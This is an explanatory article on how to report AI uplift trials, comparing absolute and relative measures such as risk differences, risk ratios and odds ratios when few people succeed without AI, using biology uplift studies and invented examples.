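# Absolute and relative measures of AI uplift when few attempts succeed without AI

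## What an uplift trial measures, and three ways to state the result

AI uplift is the change in people's success at a task that comes from giving them AI help. The term is used mostly in the debate about misuse. Governments and AI companies want to know whether people who could not make a biological weapon or break into a protected network with a search engine could do so with a chatbot, and how large the difference would be. To find out, researchers run uplift trials, in which some people attempt a task with AI help and others attempt it without.

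There are two broad ways to state the result of such a trial. An absolute measure gives the difference between the groups, such as 4 more people in every 100 succeeding, while a relative measure gives the multiple, such as five times as many people succeeding. Both figures can describe the same trial, but the relative one sounds much larger when few people succeed without AI. Researchers have not settled on one form. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies with human participants from 2023 to 2026, with results given as a p-value, a description of who passed and who failed, or a multiple such as 2.53.

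### How the trial works

As in many medical trials, researchers randomly assign participants to a control arm, which works without AI, or an AI arm, which works with it. If participants chose for themselves, the keener or better trained might pick the AI, and their success would then reflect their motivation or training as much as the AI's help. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, including ones nobody thought to measure. A gap in success too large to be due to chance must then come from the AI access or from something else the researchers gave only one arm, such as extra training.

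*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presumes an improvement. The objection is fair, since AI help can also make no difference or make people do worse, and a trial has to be able to detect that. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such trials for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, also consider the word a misnomer but keep it because the field has adopted it. Used neutrally, the term also covers zero and negative effects.

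The control arm normally has the internet, because the question is what AI adds to the tools people already have. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) say that people working without AI should have web search and documentation, or the trial will make them look less capable than they are. But internet access is hard to hold fixed, because search engines now show AI-written answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, mentions control arms with "2023 level online resources" and notes that parts of the internet already look rather different. Participants can also cheat by using AI themselves. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients in the control group probably cannot get the drug. When control participants get useful help from AI, more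 of them succeed and the trial understates the uplift.

No ethics board would let volunteers build a weapon, so researchers use proxy tasks, which are safe or easier tasks that call on similar skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public example in a physical laboratory. The researchers brought 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 to the control arm, which had the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to the AI arm, which had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The tasks modelled the steps a biologist takes to build a virus from its known genetic sequence, but the cells, bacteria and virus were harmless or nearly so, and the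 separate tasks did not combine to make a dangerous product.

Each task had a pass mark. For cell culture, a participant had to carry human cells through three successive transfers to fresh dishes, with at least 85% of the cells alive after the second and third. To succeed on the main outcome, a participant had to pass all three of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm each sample came from. Twenty-five people dropped out or missed too many sessions. The main analysis counted them as non-completers, so the rates cover everyone assigned to an arm.

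Anyone who applies the results of such a trial to real attacks has to infer from a proxy task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that performance on proxy tasks does not always predict what people do in realistic settings. The participants are proxies too, usually students or professionals in place of attackers. An attack can also have several routes, so a trial that finds no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on the others.

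Success without AI is often rare in these trials because safety researchers worry most about tasks that few people can do, and they usually test them on novices. If nine people in ten could already do something dangerous with a search engine, AI could raise the success rate by at most ten percentage points. Long procedures lower the success rate further, because failing any one step means failing the whole procedure. When Hong and colleagues planned their trial, they used pilot simulations in which the control arm passed the three core tasks at rates of 53%, 58.5% and 42%, but passed all three only 18.8% of the time. Experts and practised forecasters, in a companion survey, expected 12%. The actual figure was 6.6%, or 5 people out of 76. In the same trial, however, 55.3% of the control arm passed the cell culture task, far more than the researchers had expected. The success rate without AI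 depends on the task, the participants and the time limit, so researchers should not assume it will be low before they have measured it.

### Baseline, risk and the three measures

Scoring every participant as a success or a failure reduces a trial to four counts, the successes and failures in each arm. Dividing successes by participants gives a rate for each arm. The control arm's rate is an estimate of the baseline, p0, which is the probability of success without AI. The AI arm's rate is an estimate of p1, the probability with it. ("Baseline" has other uses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that some researchers mean a measurement of the same people before the trial began, which is no substitute for a control arm.)

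The measures that compare p0 with p1 have "risk" in their names because they come from epidemiology, where the outcome is typically a death or an illness. In *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the standard handbook for people who review medical trials, Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) acknowledge that a neutral word such as "probability" would be better, since the outcome may be welcome, but they keep "risk" by convention. In an uplift trial, a risk of 5% means a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds, regardless of how much damage would follow.

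The three measures are:

- Risk difference = p1 − p0
- Risk ratio = p1 / p0
- Odds ratio = [p1 / (1 − p1)] / [p0 / (1 − p0)]

If AI makes no difference, the risk difference is 0 and both ratios are 1. The risk difference is the absolute measure, and the two ratios are relative. When people say "five times as likely", they normally mean the risk ratio.

The difference between two percentages is measured in percentage points. When the success rate goes from 1% to 5%, it rises by 4 percentage points, or 400% of its starting value. Calling this "a 4% increase" is a mistake, because that would mean a rise from 1% to 1.04%, and readers cannot detect the error. A similar problem arises in medicine with reductions in risk. *Pre-referral rectal artesunate in severe malaria*, a critique of a trial of an emergency malaria treatment, objects that the trial's summary gave a risk reduction of almost 50%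 when the absolute decrease in the same patients was 1.9 percentage points.

A risk is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, while odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. Training slides from Cochrane, the organisation that publishes the handbook, give two examples from trials of caffeine. In one, 5 people out of 65 had a headache, so the risk was 5/65, or 0.077, and the odds were 5/60, or 0.083. In the other, 130 people out of 165 were still awake, so the risk was 130/165, or 0.79, and the odds were 130/35, or 3.71. Risk and odds are nearly equal when an outcome is rare and far apart when it is common. An odds ratio is therefore close to the risk ratio when the outcome is rare in both groups, but can be much further from it when the outcome is common.

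Dividing 1 by the risk difference gives the number of assisted attempts needed, on average, to produce one success that would not have happened without AI. Medicine's counterpart is the number needed to treat, the average number of patients doctors must treat to prevent one bad outcome. Laupacis and colleagues proposed that measure in 1988, according to *Calculation of NNTs in RCTs with time-to-event outcomes*. The AI version contains no information beyond the risk difference, but many people find "one in 25" easier to picture than "4 percentage points". It is undefined when the two arms do equally well, because the risk difference is then zero. The risk ratio is also undefined in one case, when nobody in the control arm succeeds.

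### Two invented trials

Suppose two trials, A and B, each test an AI system with 200 people in the control arm and 200 in the AI arm. Few people can do the task in trial A without help, but the task in trial B is much easier.

| | Trial A | Trial B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes without AI | 2 of 200 (1%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Successes with AI | 10 of 200 (5%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Risk difference | 4 percentage points | 40 percentage points |
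| Risk ratio | 5 | 2 |
| Odds ratio | 5.2 | 6 |
| Assisted attempts per extra success | 25 | 2.5 |

In trial A, the odds of success are 10 to 190 (0.0526) with AI and 2 to 198 (0.0101) without it. Dividing the odds with AI by the odds without it gives an odds ratio of 5.2. In trial B, the odds are 160 to 40 (4) with AI and 80 to 120 (0.667) without it, so the odds ratio is 6.

The risk ratio and the risk difference rank the two AI systems differently. The risk ratio is higher for the system in trial A, which multiplied the success rate by five, while the system in trial B only doubled it. The risk difference is higher for the system in trial B, which produced 80 extra successes, compared with 8 in trial A. The odds ratio is also higher for B, although it is a relative measure like the risk ratio, so the difference in ranking is not simply between relative and absolute measures. *Rank reversal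 in indirect comparisons* (Norton, Miller and colleagues, 2012) proved that sorting medical treatments by risk ratio, risk difference or odds ratio can produce very different rankings.

Part of the explanation is that the risk ratio in trial B could not exceed 2.5, because 40% succeeded without AI and at most 100% could succeed with it. In trial A, the maximum ratio was 100. The higher the baseline, the lower the maximum risk ratio, however good the AI is.

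No single measure in the table is enough to recover the two success rates it was calculated from. A risk ratio of 5 could mean a rise from 1% to 5%, from 0.01% to 0.05%, or from 20% to 100%. A risk difference of 4 percentage points could mean a rise from 1% to 5% or from 50% to 54%. An odds ratio of 6 could mean a rise from 40% to 80%, as in trial B, or from 1% to about 5.7%. A reader who learns only that AI made people "five times as likely to succeed" cannot tell whether success with AI is nearly certain or still very unlikely.

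Readers can work out the baseline from the risk difference and the risk ratio together, unless the ratio is exactly 1. They subtract 1 from the ratio, then divide the difference by the result. In trial A, that is 4 points divided by 4, or 1%. The same calculation gives a risk of about 4% without the treatment in the malaria trial. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes that the CONSORT guidelines, medicine's rules for reporting trials, recommend giving relative measures alongside absolute ones. Printing the four counts is simpler still, and also shows how much evidence there is.

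Every figure so far is an estimate, and a second run of trial A with other people would almost certainly give different counts. Higgins and colleagues hold that every estimate should come with a measure of its uncertainty. The usual choice is a 95% confidence interval, a range computed so that, over repeated trials, 95% of such ranges contain the true value. The standard approximate formulas, which are rough when an arm has only two successes, give an interval of 1.1 to 22 for trial A's risk ratio of 5, and 1.7 to 2.4 for trial B's ratio of 2. B's interval lies wholly inside A's, so the evidence that A has the higher risk ratio is weak. B's risk difference is clearly larger, because the intervals are 0.7 to 7.3 percentage points for A and 31 to 49 for B.

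Real trials are often smaller than these. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot that compared people who had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet with people who had only the internet. The pilot was too small to yield statistically significant results. Even the trial by Hong and colleagues left a wide range of possible effects. In that trial, 4 of 77 people completed the core tasks with AI and 5 of 76 completed them without it. Hong and colleagues had specified a difference between proportions as their main quantity, but the effect size they report beside these success rates is a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

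They also report a credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. A Bayesian analysis starts from a stated range of plausible values, updates it with the data, and produces a probability for every possible size of effect. A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, if you accept the starting assumptions and the model. Their analysis pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial and estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 for a "typical" task of this kind, with a credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end matches that of the confidence interval by coincidence. The confidence interval concerns people who completed three particular tasks, while the credible interval concerns a single task that nobody in the trial attempted.

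## Why an odds ratio of four does not mean four times as likely

In the invented trial B, AI doubled the success rate, but the odds ratio was 6. Reading that 6 as "six times as likely" would badly overestimate the effect. The same mistake is easy to make with real trials. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) states in its abstract that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than novices without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. (In silico work is done on a computer instead of in a laboratory, and dual-use knowledge can serve both research and weapons.) The results section labels the same interval an odds-ratio interval and reports that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is a multiple of roughly 3.5 and a gain of about 12 percentage points.

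The team, from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, recruited two groups of people new to biology. Ten of them, mostly from fields such as English and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They used AI on every other task, so the researchers could compare each person's performance with and without it. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program in Python. They did longer coding tasks, usually one each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. There were eight sets of tasks, and the longest allowed 13 hours. People with AI could use several leading models of mid-2025, while people without it had ordinary web search.

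### Where odds ratios come from

Nobody needs odds to compare two success rates. They come in when researchers want to allow for other things that affect success, such as a participant's skill or the difficulty of a question. The usual tool for outcomes that are either a success or a failure is logistic regression, a model that predicts the probability of success from several factors at once. A model that added the effects directly to the probability could produce nonsense: someone with a 90% chance of success who got a 20-point boost would have a 110% chance. Logistic regression avoids this by adding the effects to the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value:

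log(odds of success) = a + b × (1 with AI, 0 without) + terms for skill, difficulty and so on

Giving someone AI adds b to the logarithm of their odds, which multiplies the odds by e^b. This multiplier is the odds ratio. Statisticians call it an adjusted odds ratio when the model contains other terms.

Logistic regression is popular partly because of its history. According to *A simple method for estimating relative risk using logistic regression*, statisticians first adapted it for case-control studies, in which researchers pick some people who have an illness and some who do not, then compare their pasts. Because the researchers decide how many ill people to include, the data cannot show how likely anyone was to fall ill, but they can still yield an odds ratio. Uplift trials do not have this restriction, so researchers can count the successes in each arm and report whatever measure they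 like.

*Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011) examined trials that five major medical journals published in 2008. Of 193 trials whose main outcome had two possible values, 24 reported an odds ratio for it. In five trials, the odds ratio differed from the risk ratio by more than 100%.

### When the two ratios agree

The odds ratio equals the risk ratio multiplied by (1 − p0)/(1 − p1), which is the failure rate without AI divided by the failure rate with it. If success is rare in both arms, both failure rates are close to 1, so their quotient is also close to 1 and the odds ratio nearly equals the risk ratio. In the invented trial A, the failure rates were 99% without AI and 95% with it, the risk ratio was 5, and the odds ratio was 5.2.

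An odds ratio can be much larger than the risk ratio even when few attempts succeed without AI. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 1% to 50%. The risk ratio is 50, but the odds ratio is 99, because the failure rate has fallen by about half. A common rule of thumb in medicine is that the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio when fewer than 10% of the comparison group have the outcome. The rule works well enough for modest effects, but it fails in this example, where the baseline is only 1%. Safety researchers worry most about AI turning a rare success into a common one, so they have to check the success rate with AI as well as the baseline.

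When the outcome is common, readers can convert. Zhang and Yu (1998), in *What's the Relative Risk?* (a different Zhang), proposed a simple way for doctors to do it, using the baseline:

risk ratio = OR / (1 − p0 + p0 × OR)

The odds of success without AI are p0/(1 − p0), and multiplying them by the odds ratio gives the odds with AI. Dividing the odds with AI by one plus those odds gives the probability of success with AI, p1 = OR × p0 / (1 − p0 + OR × p0). Dividing p1 by p0 gives the risk ratio.

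Here is what an odds ratio of 4 means at five different baselines:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| 1% | 3.9% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 17.4% | 3.5 | 12.4 |
| 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 30 |
| 50% | 80% | 1.6 | 30 |

"Four times as likely" describes the top two rows fairly well but the bottom two poorly. Zhang and Yu point out that an odds ratio below 1 is misleading in the opposite direction. If AI made people less successful, the odds ratio would exaggerate how much less likely they were to succeed.

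### Reading the 4.16

With an odds ratio of 4.16 and a baseline of 5%, the formula gives a risk ratio of 3.6 and a success rate of 18%, which fits the "over 17%" that Zhang and colleagues report. If 4.16 were a risk ratio, the success rate with AI would be about 21%. Their success rates therefore support the results section, which labels 4.16 an odds ratio, over the wording of the abstract. Converting the ends of the interval the same way gives a risk ratio between about 2.4 and 5.3, but this treats the estimated 5% baseline as exact.

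A reader who mistakes the odds ratio of 4.16 for a risk ratio overestimates the risk ratio by only about a sixth, because the baseline success rate is low. But readers can't tell this from the abstract, which omits both success rates and doesn't mention odds. The abstract on the website of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, has the same wording.

The scales also get mixed in the comparisons between tests. Two of the eight task sets were the Virology Capabilities Test, about solving problems in virology experiments, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, about working with organisms that infect people. In both, participants had to pick out the correct statements from a list. Treating the average score as the share of questions answered correctly, the results were:

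| | Virology test | Pathogen test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 5.1% | 10.4% |
| Correct with AI | 27.7% | 41.3% |
| Risk difference | 22.6 points | 30.9 points |
| Risk ratio | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Odds ratio | 7.1 | 6.1 |

The gap between people with and without AI was larger in percentage points on the pathogen test than on the virology test, but the ratio between their scores was smaller. Zhang and colleagues call the gap on the pathogen test "even larger", but support this with a ratio, writing that people with AI scored nearly four times as high as people without it. They also say that a coding task about breaking up gene fragments showed the largest difference of all, with average scores of 0.167 without AI and 0.778 with it. That difference of 61 percentage points is the largest in points, but the score with AI was 4.7 times as high as without it, a smaller ratio than on the virology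 test.

Some of their other results are in percentage points. For example, they estimate from what participants wrote about the tasks that AI raised the share of responses expressing confidence by 33.3 points. A reader who wants to compare these figures first has to work out which scale each one uses.

### One odds ratio in every group and another overall

Zhang and colleagues report the rise from 5% to over 17% "after adjusting for variability", which suggests that the figures come from a regression model. Their appendix describes such models for the written responses, including logistic regressions with terms for individual participants and questions. If they estimated accuracy in a similar way, the 4.16 is harder to interpret for a further reason, unrelated to how common success is in the trial as a whole.

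Suppose half the people in a trial are beginners, who succeed 2% of the time without AI, and the other half have some training and succeed 50% of the time without it. Suppose also that AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by 9.

| | Beginners | Trained people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without AI | 2% | 50% | 26% |
| Success with AI | 15.5% | 90% | 52.8% |
| Odds ratio | 9 | 9 | 3.2 |
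| Risk ratio | 7.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Risk difference | 13.5 points | 40 points | 26.8 points |

The odds ratio is 9 for both beginners and trained people, but 3.2 for everyone together, even though the two arms contain the same mix of people. This happens because odds rise steeply as a probability approaches 100%. Trained people with AI succeed 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. Averaging them with the beginners who have AI lowers the success rate to 52.8%, which is odds of about 1.1 to 1.

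Statisticians call this property non-collapsibility. It is separate from confounding, in which the groups being compared differ in something else that affects the outcome, such as skill. Random assignment prevents confounding, at least on average, but not non-collapsibility. *Making apples from oranges* explains that even in an ideal randomised trial of any size, with no dropouts, the odds ratio changes when researchers adjust for a characteristic that predicts the outcome.

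Averaging over people can greatly change the odds ratio. In an example from the same paper, a treatment multiplies each person's odds of the outcome by 10, but the odds ratio for the whole group is about 1.6, because people differ so much in a background characteristic that most are almost certain to have the outcome, or almost certain not to, whether or not they are treated.

The risk ratio does not have this problem. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, calls it collapsible, unlike the odds ratio. In the table, the overall risk ratio and the overall risk difference each lie between the figures for the two groups, as an average should.

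*Marginal and Conditional Confounding Using Logits* calls the odds ratio for everyone together "marginal" because it averages over the population. The odds ratio among people who share the same characteristics is conditional. In the example, the marginal odds ratio is 3.2 and the conditional one is 9. Both are correct. The conditional odds ratio measures how much AI would change the odds for a beginner or a trained person, while the marginal one compares the odds of success in a whole population with AI and without it.

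A model with a term for each participant and each question in effect treats every combination of person and question as a separate group. The ten people in the written part of the trial gave several hundred answers between them, and answers from the same person are not independent. Ignoring this could make the interval too narrow, so researchers have a good reason to include the terms. But the terms also change the meaning of the odds ratio, which now compares the same person attempting the same question with and without AI. The more the people and questions vary, the further this odds ratio tends to be from the marginal one, so two teams could correctly report different odds ratios from the same answers.

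This also limits the conversion formula. Someone who knew only the adjusted odds ratio of 9 and the overall baseline of 26% would calculate a risk ratio of 2.9, but the true figure is 2.0. The formula fails because the odds ratio applies within each group, while the baseline is an average over both. Zhang and Yu intended their method for adjusted odds ratios, but statisticians have strongly criticised it. A safer approach is to use the statistical model to predict each person's probability of success with and without AI, then compare the average of each set of predictions.

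In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, too, the 5% and 17% may be the statistical model's predictions for a typical participant on a typical question. If so, their ratio of about 3.5 applies to that typical case, and the ratio across all answers could be different. A count of right and wrong answers in each condition, for each task set, would let readers check.

### Why low success rates help, and when they do not

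Non-collapsibility has little effect when success is rare in every group. If the two groups in the example had baselines of 0.1% and 1%, and an odds ratio of 9 in each, the overall odds ratio would be 8.7. This is because odds and probabilities are nearly equal at such low rates, so the odds ratio behaves almost like a risk ratio.

A low overall success rate does not guarantee that the odds ratio will be close to the risk ratio. Cummings, in *The Relative Merits of Risk Ratios and Odds Ratios*, states that the outcome must be rare in all the strata (subgroups) that the analysis uses. Suppose 98% of participants are complete novices with a baseline success rate of 0.1%, and the other 2% already have the skills and succeed half the time. AI multiplies everyone's odds by 9. Overall, 1.1% succeed without AI and 2.7% succeed with it, so success is rare in both arms. But the risk ratio is 2.4,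 while a model that separated the two kinds of participant would give an odds ratio of 9.

Something like this could easily happen in an uplift trial, because a few of the "novices" may have more laboratory experience than they admitted, or a few questions may be much easier than the rest. A reader who checked only that both overall success rates were low would wrongly conclude that an adjusted odds ratio shows roughly how many times as likely success is with AI.

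### For and against the odds ratio

One advantage of the odds ratio is symmetry. As Cummings explains, the odds ratio for an outcome is the inverse of the odds ratio for its opposite. In trial B, the odds ratio is 6 for success and 1/6 for failure, so it makes no difference which one a researcher counts. The risk ratio lacks this symmetry. In trial B, AI doubled the success rate and cut the failure rate to a third. In trial A, it multiplied the success rate by five but cut the failure rate by only 4%, from 99% to 95%. Symmetry can matter a great deal in medicine, where one doctor may count deaths and another survivors, but it matters less in uplift trials, where everyone is interested in successes.

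The odds ratio also has no upper limit, unlike the risk ratio. A risk ratio of 5 cannot apply to people who succeed 30% of the time without AI, because it would give them a 150% chance of success. Any odds ratio, applied to any baseline between 0% and 100%, gives a chance of success below 100%, which makes it convenient for a model that covers both novices and experts. Some of its defenders argue that it carries over better from one baseline to another, but other epidemiologists dispute this.

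Very few people think in odds. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* discusses a trial of subsidised malaria tests, in which the subsidy made people 1.45 times as likely to get tested. The odds ratio was 2.7, which people naturally read as "2.7 times more likely". But the two ratios together imply that about half the people without the subsidy got tested, so the subsidy could not have doubled the rate. The paper warns that careful wording may not prevent this misreading, because journalists and other readers tend to turn "2.7 times the odds" into "2.7 times as likely".

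When success rates are very high, the odds ratio can make a small gain look large. If AI raised the success rate from 98% to 99%, the odds of success would go from 49 to 99, an odds ratio of about 2, although only one more person in every hundred would succeed.

Researchers can keep most of the advantages of odds ratios by fitting a logistic regression, and avoid most of the drawbacks by not reporting an odds ratio as their headline result. They can use the fitted model to estimate the success rate in each arm, then calculate the risk ratio and risk difference from those rates.

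## When hardly anyone in the control arm succeeds

Suppose the five people who completed the core tasks without AI in the trial by Hong and colleagues had failed, so that 0 of 76 succeeded without AI and 4 of 77 succeeded with it. The risk difference would be 5.2 percentage points. The risk ratio would be undefined, though people often call it infinite. The odds ratio would also be undefined.

"Infinitely more likely" sounds like overwhelming evidence, but it would rest on four people. Fisher's exact test, a common test for small counts, shows how easily chance could have produced such a split. Suppose AI makes no difference, so that the same four people would have succeeded in either arm. Random assignment then decides which arm each of them lands in. The arms are almost the same size, so this is close to tossing a coin four times, and the chance that all four land in the AI arm is about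 1 in 16. The exact calculation is:

(77 × 76 × 75 × 74) / (153 × 152 × 151 × 150) = 0.062

This is the one-sided P value, the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. A two-sided test also counts equally extreme results in the other direction and gives 0.12. Researchers usually want a two-sided P value below 0.05.

With two large arms of equal size and no successes in the control arm, it takes six successes in the AI arm for Fisher's test to give a p-value below 0.05, whether each arm has 80 people or 80,000. In the larger trial, those six successes would be a gain of less than a hundredth of a percentage point, though the ratio of success rates would be "infinite" in both trials.

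Some researchers make the opposite mistake and draw no conclusion from a trial in which one arm had no events. Möller and Ahrenfeldt (2021) point out in *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* that this is odd. If a fall in risk from 10% to 1% can count as strong evidence, a fall from 10% to zero in a trial of the same size should too. If 40 of 77 people had succeeded with AI and none of 76 without it, it would be unreasonable to attribute the difference to chance.

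### How much one success matters

Here is the same invented trial with a few successes in the control arm:

| Successes without AI (of 76) | Successes with AI (of 77) | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | undefined | 5.2 points |
| 1 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.9 points |
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.6 points |
| 3 | 4 | 1.3 | 1.2 points |

Each extra success in the control arm lowers the difference by 1.3 percentage points. The first success takes the ratio from undefined to 3.9, and the second halves it. Chance alone could easily cause such changes. If the true baseline were 1 in 76, a control arm of 76 people would have no successes 37% of the time, one success 37% of the time and two successes 19% of the time. The ratio would therefore be undefined in more than a third of identical trials.

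*Sparse data bias* (Greenland, Mansournia and Altman, 2016) gives an example from a study of childhood leukaemia near nuclear reprocessing plants. Among the children whose fathers had high radiation exposure, three had leukaemia and one did not. Among the others, one had it and 19 did not. The odds ratio is 57, but moving one child with leukaemia from the first group to the second would cut it to 19.

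Ratios from sparse data also tend to be too far from 1, so a large true effect will usually look even larger. Adjusting for other factors can make this worse because it splits the few events among smaller groups. Greenland and colleagues discuss another study, of patients admitted to intensive care after joint replacement, in which the odds ratio for smoking rose from 10.6 to 65 when the researchers put 12 variables into a logistic regression. That study had 120 admissions to intensive care, and most uplift trials have far fewer successes on their hardest tasks.

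### Adding a fraction of a success

A common remedy is to add a small number, c, to each of the four counts before calculating the ratio. This is called a continuity correction. With x successes among n people in each arm, *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies* gives the corrected ratio as:

risk ratio = [(x1 + c) / (n1 + 2c)] / [(x0 + c) / (n0 + 2c)]

The usual choice for c is 0.5, as if one more person had joined each arm and half succeeded. For 0 of 76 against 4 of 77, the result depends heavily on c:

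| Added to each count | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 0.6 to 41 |
| 0.5 | 8.9 | 0.5 to 162 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 0.08 to 21,000 |

The trial gives no reason to prefer one row over another. The ratio grows without limit as c approaches zero, so a researcher could get almost any large multiple by choosing c after seeing the data. The risk difference hardly changes, from 5.1 points when c is 0.5 to 5.2 when c is 0.1.

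Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) note in the Cochrane handbook chapter *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* that most software for combining trials automatically adds 0.5 when a count is zero. They warn that this usually biases the estimate towards no difference. It can also create an apparent effect when the arms are unequal in size. If nobody succeeded among 150 people with AI or 50 people without it, adding 0.5 to each count of successes and failures would give a risk ratio of 0.34, as if AI had cut the success rate by two thirds. In 2004, Sweeting and colleagues proposed adding more to the larger arm. In this example, adding 0.75 to each count in the AI arm and 0.25 to each count in the control arm gives a ratio of exactly 1.

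*The impact of continuity correction methods in Cochrane reviews with single-zero trials* compared the fixed correction with methods that don't use it. The odds ratio changed by roughly a fifth or more in about 30% of the meta-analyses.

### The rule of three

A count of zero still limits how high the baseline could be. If each attempt has probability p of success, the chance that n people all fail is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p rises to about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as an upper 95% limit on the success rate when nobody has succeeded. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this limit to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients with no complications.

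For 0 of 76, the one-sided upper limit is 3.9%. An ordinary two-sided interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit is higher, at about 3.7/n, or 4.9%.

*If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, made the rule well known. In their example, an old contrast agent (a substance that makes scans clearer) causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and doctors give a new one to 167 patients without any reactions. The upper limit on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the old agent's risk, so the lack of reactions doesn't show that the new agent is safer.

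A result of 0 successes out of 76 is compatible with a baseline success rate of 3% or one in a million. To show with 95% confidence that the baseline is below 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 people in the control arm, and all of them would have to fail.

Using the upper limit in place of the missing baseline is incautious about misuse, because a high estimate of what people can do without AI leads to a low estimate of what AI adds. In the invented trial, this would give a risk ratio of 5.2/3.9, or 1.3, and a gain of 1.2 points.

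Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) describe a medical version of this mistake in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper limit as the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using their best estimate of the rate gave 5.3%.

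A zero in the AI arm is more useful for limiting the absolute gain, because the gain cannot exceed the success rate with AI. If 0 of 77 people succeeded with AI, the rule of three would put the gain at no more than 3.9 percentage points. The ratio would have no such limit. Deeks and colleagues explain that a trial with no successes in either arm contains no information about the ratio, since two very low rates could be equal or differ by a factor of a thousand.

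### Intervals with no upper end

Researchers can also leave the ratio undefined and work out which values the data rule out. To compute a score interval, they find the best-fitting pair of success rates for each possible ratio and discard the ratio if that pair fits the data too poorly. When nobody succeeds in the control arm, they can discard ratios for being too small but never for being too large, because the true control success rate could always be closer to zero. For 0 of 76 against 4 of 77, the 95% score interval for the risk ratio runs from about 1.05 to infinity.

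An exact interval uses the actual probability of each possible count instead of an approximation. For the odds ratio, which is close to the risk ratio here, the exact interval corresponding to Fisher's test runs from 0.66 to infinity. "No effect" is well inside this interval but just outside the score interval.

Both calculations are valid. Exact methods guarantee at least 95% coverage and often exceed it, which makes their intervals wider. *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2011) discusses a trial of epinephrine (adrenaline) for children in cardiac arrest, in which 7 of 34 survived for a day on the standard dose and 1 of 34 on a high dose. Fisher's test gives P = 0.054, but a different exact test, which does not treat the total number of survivors as fixed, gives 0.028. With so few events, a researcher who tried several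 methods could choose a P value above or below 0.05, so it matters that researchers specify the method before they see the results.

The methods disagree less as trials grow. Möller and Ahrenfeldt compared methods on trials with no events in one arm and 10% in the other. They put the arm with no events in the numerator of the ratio, so the estimate was zero and only the upper limit remained to be calculated. With 20 people per arm, five methods based on the odds ratio gave upper limits from 1.9 to 5.3. With 200 per arm, the limits ranged only from 0.15 to 0.19. When the control arm is the one with no events, they recommend inverting the usual ratio so that the control arm is in the numerator.

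Climate scientists face the same problem when they estimate how much human emissions have raised the chance of a heatwave or flood. They compare simulations of the actual climate with simulations of a world without those emissions, and sometimes the event never happens in the second set. *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (2017) notes that some methods still give an interval. *Quantile-based bias correction and uncertainty quantification of extreme event attribution statements* (2016) argues that the lower limit of the ratio is more relevant than the best estimate, because it reflects both the size of the effect and the uncertainty about it.

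The argument applies well to uplift. "At least 1.05 times as likely" describes four successes against none far more accurately than "infinitely more likely" does. But the lower limit on its own may be less reliable than it appears. Laud's *Equal-tailed confidence intervals for comparison of rates* shows that many 95% intervals do not leave a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

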